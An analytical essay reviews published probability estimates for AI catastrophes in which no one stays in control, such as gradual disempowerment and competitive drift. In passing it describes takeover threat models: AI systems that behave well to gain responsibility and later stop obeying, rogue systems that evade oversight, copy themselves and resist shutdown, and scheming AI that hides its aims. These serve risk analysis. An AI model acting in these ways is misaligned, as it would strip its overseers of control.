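# Why AI catastrophes that leave no one in control seldom get a probability of their own

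## Losing control to no one, and what a probability of it requires

Research on the long-term dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the extreme case permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. People could still be numerous and prosperous. The definition leaves open whether AI systems, a small group of humans, or nobody holds the influence that humanity lost.

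In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain decisive control by seeking power themselves. Suppose a country has handed its police, civil service and army to AI systems, which have behaved well for years because good behaviour brought them more responsibility. One day a general gives an order and nothing happens. The government tries to respond through the same automated systems and also fails. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes an outcome much like this in *What failure looks like* (2019).

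In a human power grab, a person or small group deliberately uses AI to seize control illegitimately. For example, a president might lose an election and refuse to leave office. Earlier rulers in that position had to worry about whether soldiers would fire on a crowd, but this president could command machines and use a surveillance system to identify the organisers before a crowd formed. The machines would make the difference because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains, a government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot push them too far, since they can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else overthrows it.

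*TASRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks to whole societies (Critch and Russell, 2023), includes a story that ends with nobody in charge. No AI system in it plots a revolt, and no company owner ends up ruling. Companies buy software that advises managers, and the software soon does the managers' jobs. Firms that insist on keeping human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, so they close. Automated mines, builders, utilities, hauliers and factories come to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap, and for some years most people live better than before, but auditors and even the companies' own boards cannot follow what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the web is using up the farmland, water and air that humans need, they depend on it for their basic needs and cannot stop it.

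An uncontrolled outcome is a lasting loss of human control that no person, group or AI planned and that leaves no single party steering events. People who estimate the risk from AI often give a probability for AI takeover and sometimes for a human power grab, but seldom for an uncontrolled outcome.

### Three forms of the uncontrolled outcome

Writers describe losing control to no one in three main ways. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation. In competitive drift, rivals each give up control or values to keep up, which leads to a result none of them chose. In a fragmented loss of control, people lose control bit by bit to many AI systems and institutions that share no plan. One future can fit all three descriptions. In the production web, for example, competition pushes firms to automate, automation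 removes people from the economy, and control ends up scattered across companies. Someone who estimated a probability for each description and added them up would count that future three times.

Competitive drift has the most familiar examples. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accident, and so looked only at the last step before the harm. They reexamined the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural. In many situations the danger stays about the same even if one actor behaves better,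 just as an avalanche depends more on the steepness of the slope than on what set it off. States face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American defence official, who expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Two governments can sincerely hold that position and still both end up with the weapons.

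Because humanity has never had a single ruler, it is unclear what a fragmented loss of control would take away. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity as having no seat of authority and no explicit objectives, and defines humanity's control as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that shape its future. On this definition, the absence of a ruler is the normal condition of history, but losing the capacity to change course would be new. That loss would come through a long accumulation of local and often sensible decisions to delegate.

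Critch and Russell put harms of this sort under "diffusion of responsibility", the class in which no one is uniquely accountable for creating or using the technology. Their real-world example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the same crash as the historical parallel for gradual loss of control and the Chilean coup of 1973 as the parallel for sudden loss of control. The contrast is apt because only the coup had plotters. But the market rebounded in less than half an hour, so while the crash is good evidence that automated systems can do large damage that nobody intended, it is not evidence that such damage lasts.

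### How people could lose influence that no one takes from them

Kulveit and colleagues give the fullest causal account. Their paper appeared in January 2025, and a version went to the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. CBS News had covered the idea by October 2026, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

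The argument starts with two reasons why institutions serve people as well as they do. One is that people act deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so an institution that treats people badly enough damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may matter more than deliberate action, and that people underrate it because they have never seen a society without it.

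Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of output for more than a century. People rely on the work of strangers for what they buy, and earn the money to buy it by being useful to other strangers. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to harder ones, but AI might do the harder ones too. Firms would then have strong reasons to replace people, because software is cheap to copy, works without rest and isn't subject to the payroll taxes or safety rules that apply to employees. Expecting replacement also brings it nearer, because firms and individuals stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have.

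Once income no longer goes mainly to workers, people also lose influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe version of this. In the mild version, relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through shares or state payments while a shrinking share of the economy serves their wants. In the severe version, absolute disempowerment, they must bid against AI-run businesses for land, energy and raw materials, and some can no longer afford necessities even though measured economic growth is strong.

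A state can stop depending on its citizens in a similar way. A government that taxes AI companies, polices with machines and drafts its laws with AI can keep holding elections but loses little by ignoring the results. The best historical support for this argument comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and which political scientists have long studied. These governments need their citizens' taxes less, their citizens take less part in politics, and the revenue buys the loyalty of elites and the military. The comparison supports the claim that citizens lose influence when the state stops depending on them. It gives weaker support to the claim that no one would be in control, because oil states do have rulers. If AI revenue worked as oil revenue has, the result might be closer to rule by a few people.

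Culture is the hardest of the three to picture. Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory and treat beliefs, customs and stories as things that spread from person to person. A creed that ruined its believers lost the people who could spread it, which put a rough limit on how harmful a creed could become. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on much of what circulates. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the posts and articles entered the training data of later models, some of which will now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small, but Sydney is a real instance of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce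 it easily.

These systems can restrain one another, as when the state regulates companies and public opinion disciplines the state. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence can also run in the opposite direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Fixing a weakness in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and supports citizens who have no work. The citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, so the arrangement is safe only while the government has goodwill toward them, which it has less and less reason to keep. Because the incentive to replace people is present in every system, none can be relied on to protect the others.

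This whole sequence could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its owner.

Some links are much better supported than others. Competitive pressure to automate needs little proof. But the steady labour share suggests that when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, the large-scale displacement on which everything else depends had not yet appeared in the aggregate figures. The final link, from weakened influence to influence that nobody can recover, rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, and their paper lists where the tipping points lie as an open research question. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that gradual disempowerment is not a separate risk.

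### Earlier versions of the idea

The first half of Christiano's post had already described what he called "going out with a whimper". Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, so institutions come to adopt measurable stand-ins, such as profit in place of value to customers and reported crime in place of actual crime. These work well for a while. Later, police forces find it easier to suppress complaints than to prevent crime, and by then the system is too complicated for people to correct. Christiano wrote that there may be no single moment at which everyone recognises that things have gone wrong.

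In an exchange with the researcher Carl Shulman under the post, Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after the slow phase, perhaps within about a year. Shulman thought the states in between were unstable, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to reverse the damage, and people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly everything. If that is right, the whimper is a short stage before an AI takeover, and an estimator could reasonably include it in the probability of a takeover. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires that the slow process be able to finish without one.

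Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew the general distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Survivors could still date the collapse in Kasirzadeh's version, but later accounts of gradual disempowerment often include no such event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats these accounts as a new class of scenario, in contrast to the sudden takeovers in the older literature.

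### What a personal probability needs

No one can estimate the chance of an uncontrolled outcome by counting past cases, because there are none. The number can only be a subjective probability, which is how strongly a person expects the event given the evidence they have. Someone who says 10 per cent should find a bet on the event about as attractive as the same bet on drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this sense of "risk" from three others that are easily confused with it: the unwanted event itself, its cause, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. Kasirzadeh also warns that data on unprecedented dangers are scarce and that numbers describe a many-sided threat poorly.

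A single forecast of 10 per cent can't be proved right or wrong by what happens, but a record of forecasts can be checked, since about one in ten of the events given a 10 per cent chance should happen. For a probability to mean even this much, the estimator has to describe the event, distinguish it from rival events, set a deadline, state the conditions and specify how to tell afterwards whether the event happened. The following sections cover these requirements in turn.

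An estimator has to describe an outcome rather than one story of how it happens. Christiano remarked that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and a commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that any one scenario, however broadly drawn, could account for most of the probability. An estimator who gives the production web scenario a probability of 0.1% has said almost nothing about how likely uncontrolled outcomes are in general. Definitions can also exclude these outcomes before anyone estimates them. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and does not count a series of smaller events that together do great harm, so a slow loss of control hardly qualifies.

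Boundaries matter because people add probabilities together. Sienicki and Sienicki show how an omission enters the sum. Let E stand for a permanent loss of the worst kind, which in their scheme means extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an estimator gives C a probability of 10 per cent and thinks humanity would escape all three permanent losses in 40 per cent of such cases. The first term is then 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent. Many people would report that as the risk from AI and leave out the second term, which covers a permanent loss without any such catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki's main example of this is gradual disempowerment. They give no figure for the second term, but insist that nobody may drop it without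 explicitly assuming that it is zero. The permanent losses can also overlap, since a disempowered humanity might later die out, so the total is not simply the sum of their separate probabilities.

Whether an event will happen by 2035 is a different question from whether it will ever happen, and a near deadline is especially likely to exclude slow events. A takeover that lasts a week fits inside almost any period, but a loss of influence that takes thirty years may be well advanced by the deadline and still not count.

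Probability estimates are easy to misread when people don't state the conditions attached to them. Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about a world in which AI can replace most human work. Somebody who finds it fairly convincing might put the chance of disempowerment in that world at 30 per cent. If they also think there is an even chance that such AI arrives within the period being considered, and see no other route to disempowerment, their overall probability is 15 per cent. Two people who agree completely could therefore quote different figures, one giving the conditional probability and the other the overall one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that estimates with different conditions, time horizons or definitions cannot be combined directly into one total.

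Last, somebody must be able to tell whether the event took place, which requires a test written in advance (forecasters call this resolution criteria). Permanence makes this difficult, because a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. It may even be unclear whether people are in control now. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment, even for military systems alone, and warns that small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority. It is harder still to say when control was lost. What counts as extinction is clear, even though no one would survive to check, whereas people living after a slow loss of control might disagree about whether it had happened.

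## The few explicit estimates

People who discuss the risk from AI often share their p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Public lists usually show one number per person. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, Elon Musk at around 20 per cent, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10 to 25 per cent and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent. Hinton has warned that people who produce these numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

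Axios notes that some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. An outcome that leaves no one in control could therefore be counted in several of the estimates Axios lists, but the list has no separate number for it. Such an outcome also fits poorly into the two ways the article says catastrophe might happen. People could turn AI into a weapon, or they could lose control of it, and the examples of lost control are rogue systems that evade oversight, copy themselves and resist shutdown.

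Globaia's interactive web page *How It Could Go* has a more careful list of the same kind. It leaves out every figure that could not be traced to the person's own words, and it marks which question each person was answering. The list covers at least four questions: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. None of the four separates people losing control to an AI from no one being in control. The page also maps 34 possible futures, most of which involve surrendering control, but it places them by how much control people keep and how well they live, not by how likely they are.

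Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. This judgement is about what present systems can do, and Axios gives no percentage with it.

Even writers who take gradual disempowerment seriously tend to express its likelihood in words rather than numbers. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls it the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. Even if "baseline" means a 90 per cent chance when nothing else goes wrong first, the overall probability could be small if something else usually does. David Krueger, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit, told Merion West in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that human extinction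 is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. That implies a probability above 50 per cent, but it covers extinction from AI as a whole.

Only a handful of people have estimated the probability of something close to an uncontrolled outcome. The claim that such estimates are rare is based on the published ones found in a search, not on a complete count. Others may exist in private documents or in long comment threads, and one of the figures below comes from such a thread.

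### Critch's 50 per cent for industrial dehumanization

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, gave the most explicit estimate in 2024. Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15 per cent and divided the other 85 per cent by cause. Critch gave a 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems and die out as a result. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do.) The other 50 per cent is for a slower process that Critch calls industrial dehumanization, in which people survive the arrival of AGI but gradually cede the Earth to it, and die out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a combination of them.

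The two figures add up to 85 per cent only because Critch defined the events so that they cannot both happen. When a reader asked how they related, Critch explained the rule. If a loss of control leads to extinction by way of automated industry, it belongs in the 35 per cent, because the loss of control was the main cause. The 50 per cent covers only extinctions in which no such event came first. This makes the estimate unusually clear, and it also allows a calculation that Critch did not write out. The chance of avoiding the first kind of extinction is 65 per cent, so the chance of industrial dehumanization among those futures is

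0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77.

Critch therefore thought humanity would have roughly a three-in-four chance of dying out even if it kept control of its first AGI systems.

Critch also estimated when extinction would become inevitable, which may be years before it happens. He placed 80 per cent of the first figure, or 28 percentage points, before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. For industrial dehumanization, he placed 80 per cent of the probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. Someone alive in 2045 could therefore be living after the point of no return without being able to prove it.

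The 50 per cent estimate depends on several assumptions. AGI has to come soon, and Critch gave it a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80 per cent chance before the end of 2029. Something like the production web in *TASRA* has to be able to run without human workers or customers. Industries that serve only people, such as health care, farming and education, have to shrink. Governments also have to fail to give those industries permanent, global protection, which Critch regarded as the main way out.

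Critch's most contestable assumption is that between 1 and 10 per cent of humans will tolerate the replacement of humanity, and gain power from the process until they too are dead. These people, called successionists, would accept machines as a successor species while foreseeing that humans will die out. Some might think humanity deserves to end, or see AI systems as humanity's children. Others might care only about their own goals, much as tobacco companies profit from making people ill. AI systems could be perfectly obedient throughout, because the people they obeyed would be successionists.

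Critch's evidence for this comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, after which Critch thought that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, were comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Developers have more influence over AI than most people do, so even a small share of them could matter. But what people tell a colleague about the distant future is weak evidence of what they would do if their own families were in danger. Critch also gave no calculation to get from a minority of that size to a probability of 50 per cent.

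Readers raised two good objections. One doubted that the slow process would have time to finish, because technology powerful enough to run an economy without people would probably also be powerful enough to kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed about extinctions that are complete within a decade, but the 50 per cent estimate mostly concerns later ones. Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be agreeing that extinction was coming and which policies would stop it, and AGI could help with both over the years as the process unfolded. The second objection seems to me more damaging, because a slow catastrophe leaves time to notice it.

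Critch's event only partly overlaps with an outcome that no one controls. It is narrower because everyone has to die, which excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have no influence. For Critch this hardly matters, since people who keep no economic or political power over machines will, "almost by definition", not avoid extinction. Someone who thinks that powerless people could survive for centuries would need a separate estimate for that outcome. The event is also broader, because it does not exclude extinction that someone intends. Critch called the process "multipolar, gradual, and effectively consensual" for a small fraction of humanity, and if some of those people work towards the result on purpose, part of the 50 per cent covers those cases.

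### Forty per cent for three outcomes together

In 2025 a participant in an online debate about gradual disempowerment gave a chance of about 40 per cent to "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy. The same person gave a 20 per cent chance to direct takeover through scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims until it can act on them. The person lowered that estimate to 10 per cent with mitigations, such as methods for restraining AI systems that their developers do not trust.

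The other side of the debate had argued that the feared feedback loops would be weak as long as AI systems were reasonably honest, had no strong legal rights and did not emerge during a global war, because owners, politicians and consumers would still know what was going on and could change course. The participant replied that people who know about a problem may still fail to act. AI companies press ahead while admitting the danger because each expects a rival to do so anyway, and governments have responded too slowly to climate change despite extensive scientific agreement. The participant added that an AI system would not need legal rights if a human let it use their bank account and sign in their name.

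These are arguments for competitive drift, but the 40 per cent covers much more than that. A president who used AI to cancel elections would count as "loss of democracy", and so would a small group that ended up owning nearly everything. The participant had begun by agreeing that power concentration was highly probable. Futures in which nobody rules could make up most of the 40 per cent or very little of it.

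The comparison with takeover is also uneven. The takeover estimate has a version with mitigations and the 40 per cent estimate does not, though better laws or institutions would presumably lower it as well. The 40 per cent is therefore either two or four times the takeover estimate, depending on which version is used. The comment doesn't give a time frame either, and a loss of democracy in the next ten years is a very different forecast from a loss of human influence in the next two hundred.

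A number for takeover alone can mislead in the opposite direction. When someone in another online discussion put a misaligned AI takeover at around 40 per cent, a reader asked whether humanity would keep a significant portion of the available resources in the remaining 60 per cent, or a few "server racks". Even without a takeover, people can keep their lives and legal property and still hold a tiny fraction of what an AI economy controls.

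### Duvenaud's 70 to 80 per cent

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and professor at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, is another co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper. In August 2025 he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that runs a podcast. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked him how much of the probability of a bad outcome came from acute disempowerment and how much from gradual disempowerment, a breakdown that is usually missing.

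Duvenaud put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but gave no separate figure for gradual disempowerment. Doom here meant a world in which almost everything Duvenaud values has been destroyed, whether or not everyone is dead. Wiblin's written summary of the episode puts the figure directly after a sentence about the high risk of gradual disempowerment, so a reader could easily take it as the probability of gradual disempowerment itself, which the transcript does not support. Earlier in the conversation, Duvenaud described the most likely future as one in which people get some way along gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or in which a much faster takeover happens. Many of the bad futures in the 70 to 80 per cent would therefore combine gradual disempowerment with failed alignment or a faster takeover.

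Duvenaud came closer to giving a breakdown when Wiblin asked how much lower the figure would be if a lively future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even one that Duvenaud does not currently find beautiful. Duvenaud lowered it to 5 to 10 per cent, for the remaining fear that a single stable power would lock in mostly wrong values. If both answers are taken at face value, the difference leaves 60 to 75 percentage points for futures in which competition wins and no single power stays in control.

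Duvenaud never made this subtraction, and the 60 to 75 points it gives are only an upper limit on the part of Duvenaud's figure that comes from uncontrolled outcomes. Competition could also win after an AI takeover, if the AI systems that displaced humanity went on to compete with each other. The gap between the two answers also comes from a change in what counts as bad, with no change in what Duvenaud expects to happen, so two people could agree on every event of the next seventy-five years and still give 75 per cent and 7 per cent.

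Duvenaud's figure depends on whether competition or coordination wins at the highest level, and he said of that question that "no one should really take my answer very seriously". Wiblin had the opposite intuition and expected either one group to take over or rival powers to agree to divide the resources between them. In support of competition, Duvenaud argued that empires have tried to fix their values in place and always failed, that no one steers global culture, and that even the human body, which seems to have complete control over its own cells, gets cancer. These examples suggest that central control tends to decay, but they are weaker evidence that it would decay by 2100, when the rulers might have AI systems that do not age, defect or tire of enforcing orders.

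### What larger groups have estimated

The closest thing to a numerical estimate from more than one person comes from an expert panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds. For each of the 24 risks they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years to 2030.

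Two of the risks, competitive dynamics and power centralization, sound close to the subject of this report. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics and 18.0 per cent for power centralization if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risk. With pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, the estimates fell to 7 and 11 per cent. The larger fall for competitive dynamics suggests the experts thought it easier to slow a race than to undo a concentration of power, though Saeri and colleagues caution that higher estimates can also fall further.

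Neither figure is the probability of a catastrophe that leaves no one in control. "Competitive dynamics" meant that AI developers or states race one another and so become more likely to release unsafe systems, which could cause many kinds of disaster, including an ordinary AI takeover. Events less severe than permanent disempowerment also counted as catastrophes, since the threshold was either more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses. If companies rushed out faulty software that cost the world economy 150 billion dollars, that would count even if every government and company stayed under human control.

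A third category, loss of human agency and autonomy, covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and may end up feeling disempowered or mentally enfeebled. Saeri and colleagues report at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from each of the 24 risks, including this one, even with mitigations. But the experts judged harm in ten areas, such as deaths, property, civil rights and privacy, and none of the ten was humanity's control over its future. The closest was damage to democratic norms, where the threshold for catastrophe was global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in". An expert who feared a prosperous world that nobody controlled had no obvious place to record that fear. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find these thresholds easier to picture for security disasters than for gradual social change.

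The categories also overlap heavily. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures, and the other six at least 5 per cent. These add up to at least 210 per cent, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot exceed 100 per cent in total. One disaster might begin with a race, involve a dangerous capability and end in a cyberattack, and three groups of experts would each have counted it. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe.

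Surveys of AI researchers usually ask a wider question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one from a 2023 survey, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave much higher figures than the rest. An uncontrolled outcome would count if it were permanent and severe, but so would an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, and the answers don't give a separate probability for each. People who came to a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the question. Before the event, their mean was 50.5 per cent and their median was about ten times the researchers'. Disagreement about AI is only part of the reason for this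 gap, since they had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed since the survey.

Forecasting platforms offer some narrower questions. For instance, 16 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a probability of 7.9 per cent for the question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*

### Why these figures have no useful average

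| Who | Date | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Number | What else the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction after people lose control of an early AGI | All dead before 2040 in most cases | None stated | 35% | Extinction through automated industry, if a loss of control came first |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction by industrial dehumanization | Last deaths by about 2050 | None stated, but the event excludes extinction from an earlier loss of control | 50% | People who knowingly help to replace humanity |
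| Participant in an online debate | 2025 | Something like gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and loss of democracy | None | None stated | About 40% | Human power grabs |
| Duvenaud, to 80,000 Hours | August 2025 | Destruction of almost everything Duvenaud values | 2100 | None stated | 70–80% | AI takeover, and stable rule by a power with wrong values |
| Duvenaud, to 80,000 Hours | August 2025 | The same, if flourishing competition counts as good | 2100 | A different judgement of value | 5–10% | Mainly stable rule by a power with wrong values |
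| Experts in Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics | 2030 | No new measures; with pragmatic measures | 16.6%; 7% | Any disaster that a race helps to cause, including purely financial ones |
| Experts in Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from power centralization | 2030 | No new measures; with pragmatic measures | 18.0%; 11% | Deliberate power grabs and severe inequality |
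| AI researchers, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | None stated | 5% (median) | AI takeover and every other route to either result |

The three most relevant figures are Critch's 50 per cent, the debate participant's 40 per cent and the middle of Duvenaud's range. They cover different outcomes, so their average, 55 per cent, would not be the probability of any one of them. A dictator who uses AI to end democracy for good would count towards the participant's 40 per cent but not Critch's 50. A misaligned AI that kills everyone in 2029 would count towards Duvenaud's figure and Critch's other figure, 35 per cent. If people were still living comfortably in 2100 but could no longer influence anything, that would count towards the participant's figure but not Critch's, and whether it counted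 towards Duvenaud's would depend on what had become of the things Duvenaud values.

Adjusting the deadlines does not rescue the average. Globaia shows how to convert a long-term probability into a yearly one. If P is the probability of disaster over n years and p is the risk in each year, then

1 − P = (1 − p)^n.

With P at 75 per cent and n at 75 years, Duvenaud's figure becomes a risk of about 1.8 per cent a year, or 37 per cent by 2050, which could be compared with Critch's estimate for the same date. But the formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, while Duvenaud expects most of the danger to come late. People might enjoy a long period of cheap goods and luxury apartments before the machine economy grows large enough to compete with them for land or energy. His implied risk by 2050 could therefore be far below 37 per cent. The formula cannot be applied to the debate participant's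 40 per cent or the researchers' 5 per cent, because neither estimate has a deadline.

The published figures also tend to come from people who already worry about the risk, so an average would mostly measure how worried those people are. Critch and Duvenaud each helped write a founding text on the subject, and people who find an idea unlikely rarely publish a probability for it.

The two estimates can still be compared, because if everyone dies by 2050, almost everything that Duvenaud values has presumably gone by 2100. Critch's 85 per cent for extinction therefore implies at least 85 per cent for Duvenaud's version of doom, which is above Duvenaud's own 70 to 80. So Critch was more pessimistic about AI as a whole. The estimates don't show who was more pessimistic about uncontrolled outcomes alone, because Critch counted only the ones that end in extinction and Duvenaud never separated them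 from the rest.

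## How "other" categories absorb these outcomes

A list of the ways AI could ruin the future usually ends with an option such as "other" or "in some other way". This option covers whatever the named scenarios leave out, which an incomplete list needs if its probabilities are to add up to 100%. Outcomes that leave no one in control often fall under it. Their probability is then included in a published number, but nobody can tell how much of that number it makes up. Experiments on more ordinary subjects also suggest that people assign a lower probability to a catch-all option than they would assign in total to the same outcomes listed by name.

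### Christiano's remaining 15 per cent

People often asked Christiano for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and in 2023 he answered several versions of the question at once. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity will have "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The figure has three parts:

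22% (AI takeover) + 9% (most people die for other reasons) + 15% (some other way) = 46%.

The 9 per cent covers causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism, either as a direct result of building AI or during the rapid change that follows. Christiano's examples for the last 15 per cent are people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments, and his list ends with an ellipsis. His breakdown gives no separate probability to a future that nobody controls, although Critch gave one to industrial dehumanization.

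Christiano put the probability that AI systems built by humans will take over at 15 per cent. He added 7 per cent for the possibility that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that do, which gives the 22 per cent for takeover. He said that only the estimate for human-built AI had much to do with his day job. He would not recommend deferring even to that, and "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else", which includes his separate 15 per cent for other ways of ruining the future.

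He also told readers to treat every number as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Imprecision that large most affects an estimate calculated as a remainder. If someone settles on a total first and then subtracts 22 and 9, a total of 33 per cent leaves 2 per cent for everything else, while a total of 66 leaves 35.

Christiano's examples could happen with or without someone in charge. If AI-written culture unintentionally drove people crazy, that would be an uncontrolled outcome. A permanent dystopia under a dictator would be closer to a human power grab. Unwise commitments could be either, depending on who made them and whether anyone still held power afterwards. So uncontrolled outcomes might make up all of this 15 per cent or almost none of it.

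Some of these outcomes would fall outside the "other" category. If people slowly lost influence and AI systems then seized what was left, that would presumably count as a takeover in Christiano's breakdown. The breakdown also has a ten-year limit, so if an economy took thirty years to push people out, that would count only if the point of no return came in the first ten.

The other 54 per cent doesn't consist entirely of good futures either. One reader imagined a dictator whom technology keeps alive for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. That outcome is reversible, but few people would call it good. A loss of control that lasted three centuries before people recovered would also count towards the 54 per cent.

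Another reader was struck that Christiano thought people were about as likely to go crazy as to lose a fight with AI. If so, the reader wrote, working on this neglected danger might be a great opportunity to reduce risk. Someone else answered that it would probably be harder to influence than a takeover, because it would come later, when superhuman AI labour was already plentiful. A researcher who posted a rival set of rough numbers gave takeover a probability close to Christiano's but was more sceptical of catastrophe without one, arguing that the world is robust and would take active effort to derail. According to the argument about competitive drift, however, ordinary competition is enough to derail it.

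### "Other scenarios" in the 2020 survey

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance. Seventy-five replied, or 56 per cent. They were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the one that happened. In shortened form, these were:

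- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easily measured goals:** AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
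- **War:** developments in AI turn a war between humans into an existential catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** one or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered any remaining possibilities. It had the highest median, at 20 per cent, while the medians for the five named scenarios were between 10 and 12.5 per cent. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100.) The mean was 25 per cent for "other" and between 15 and 18 per cent for the named scenarios.

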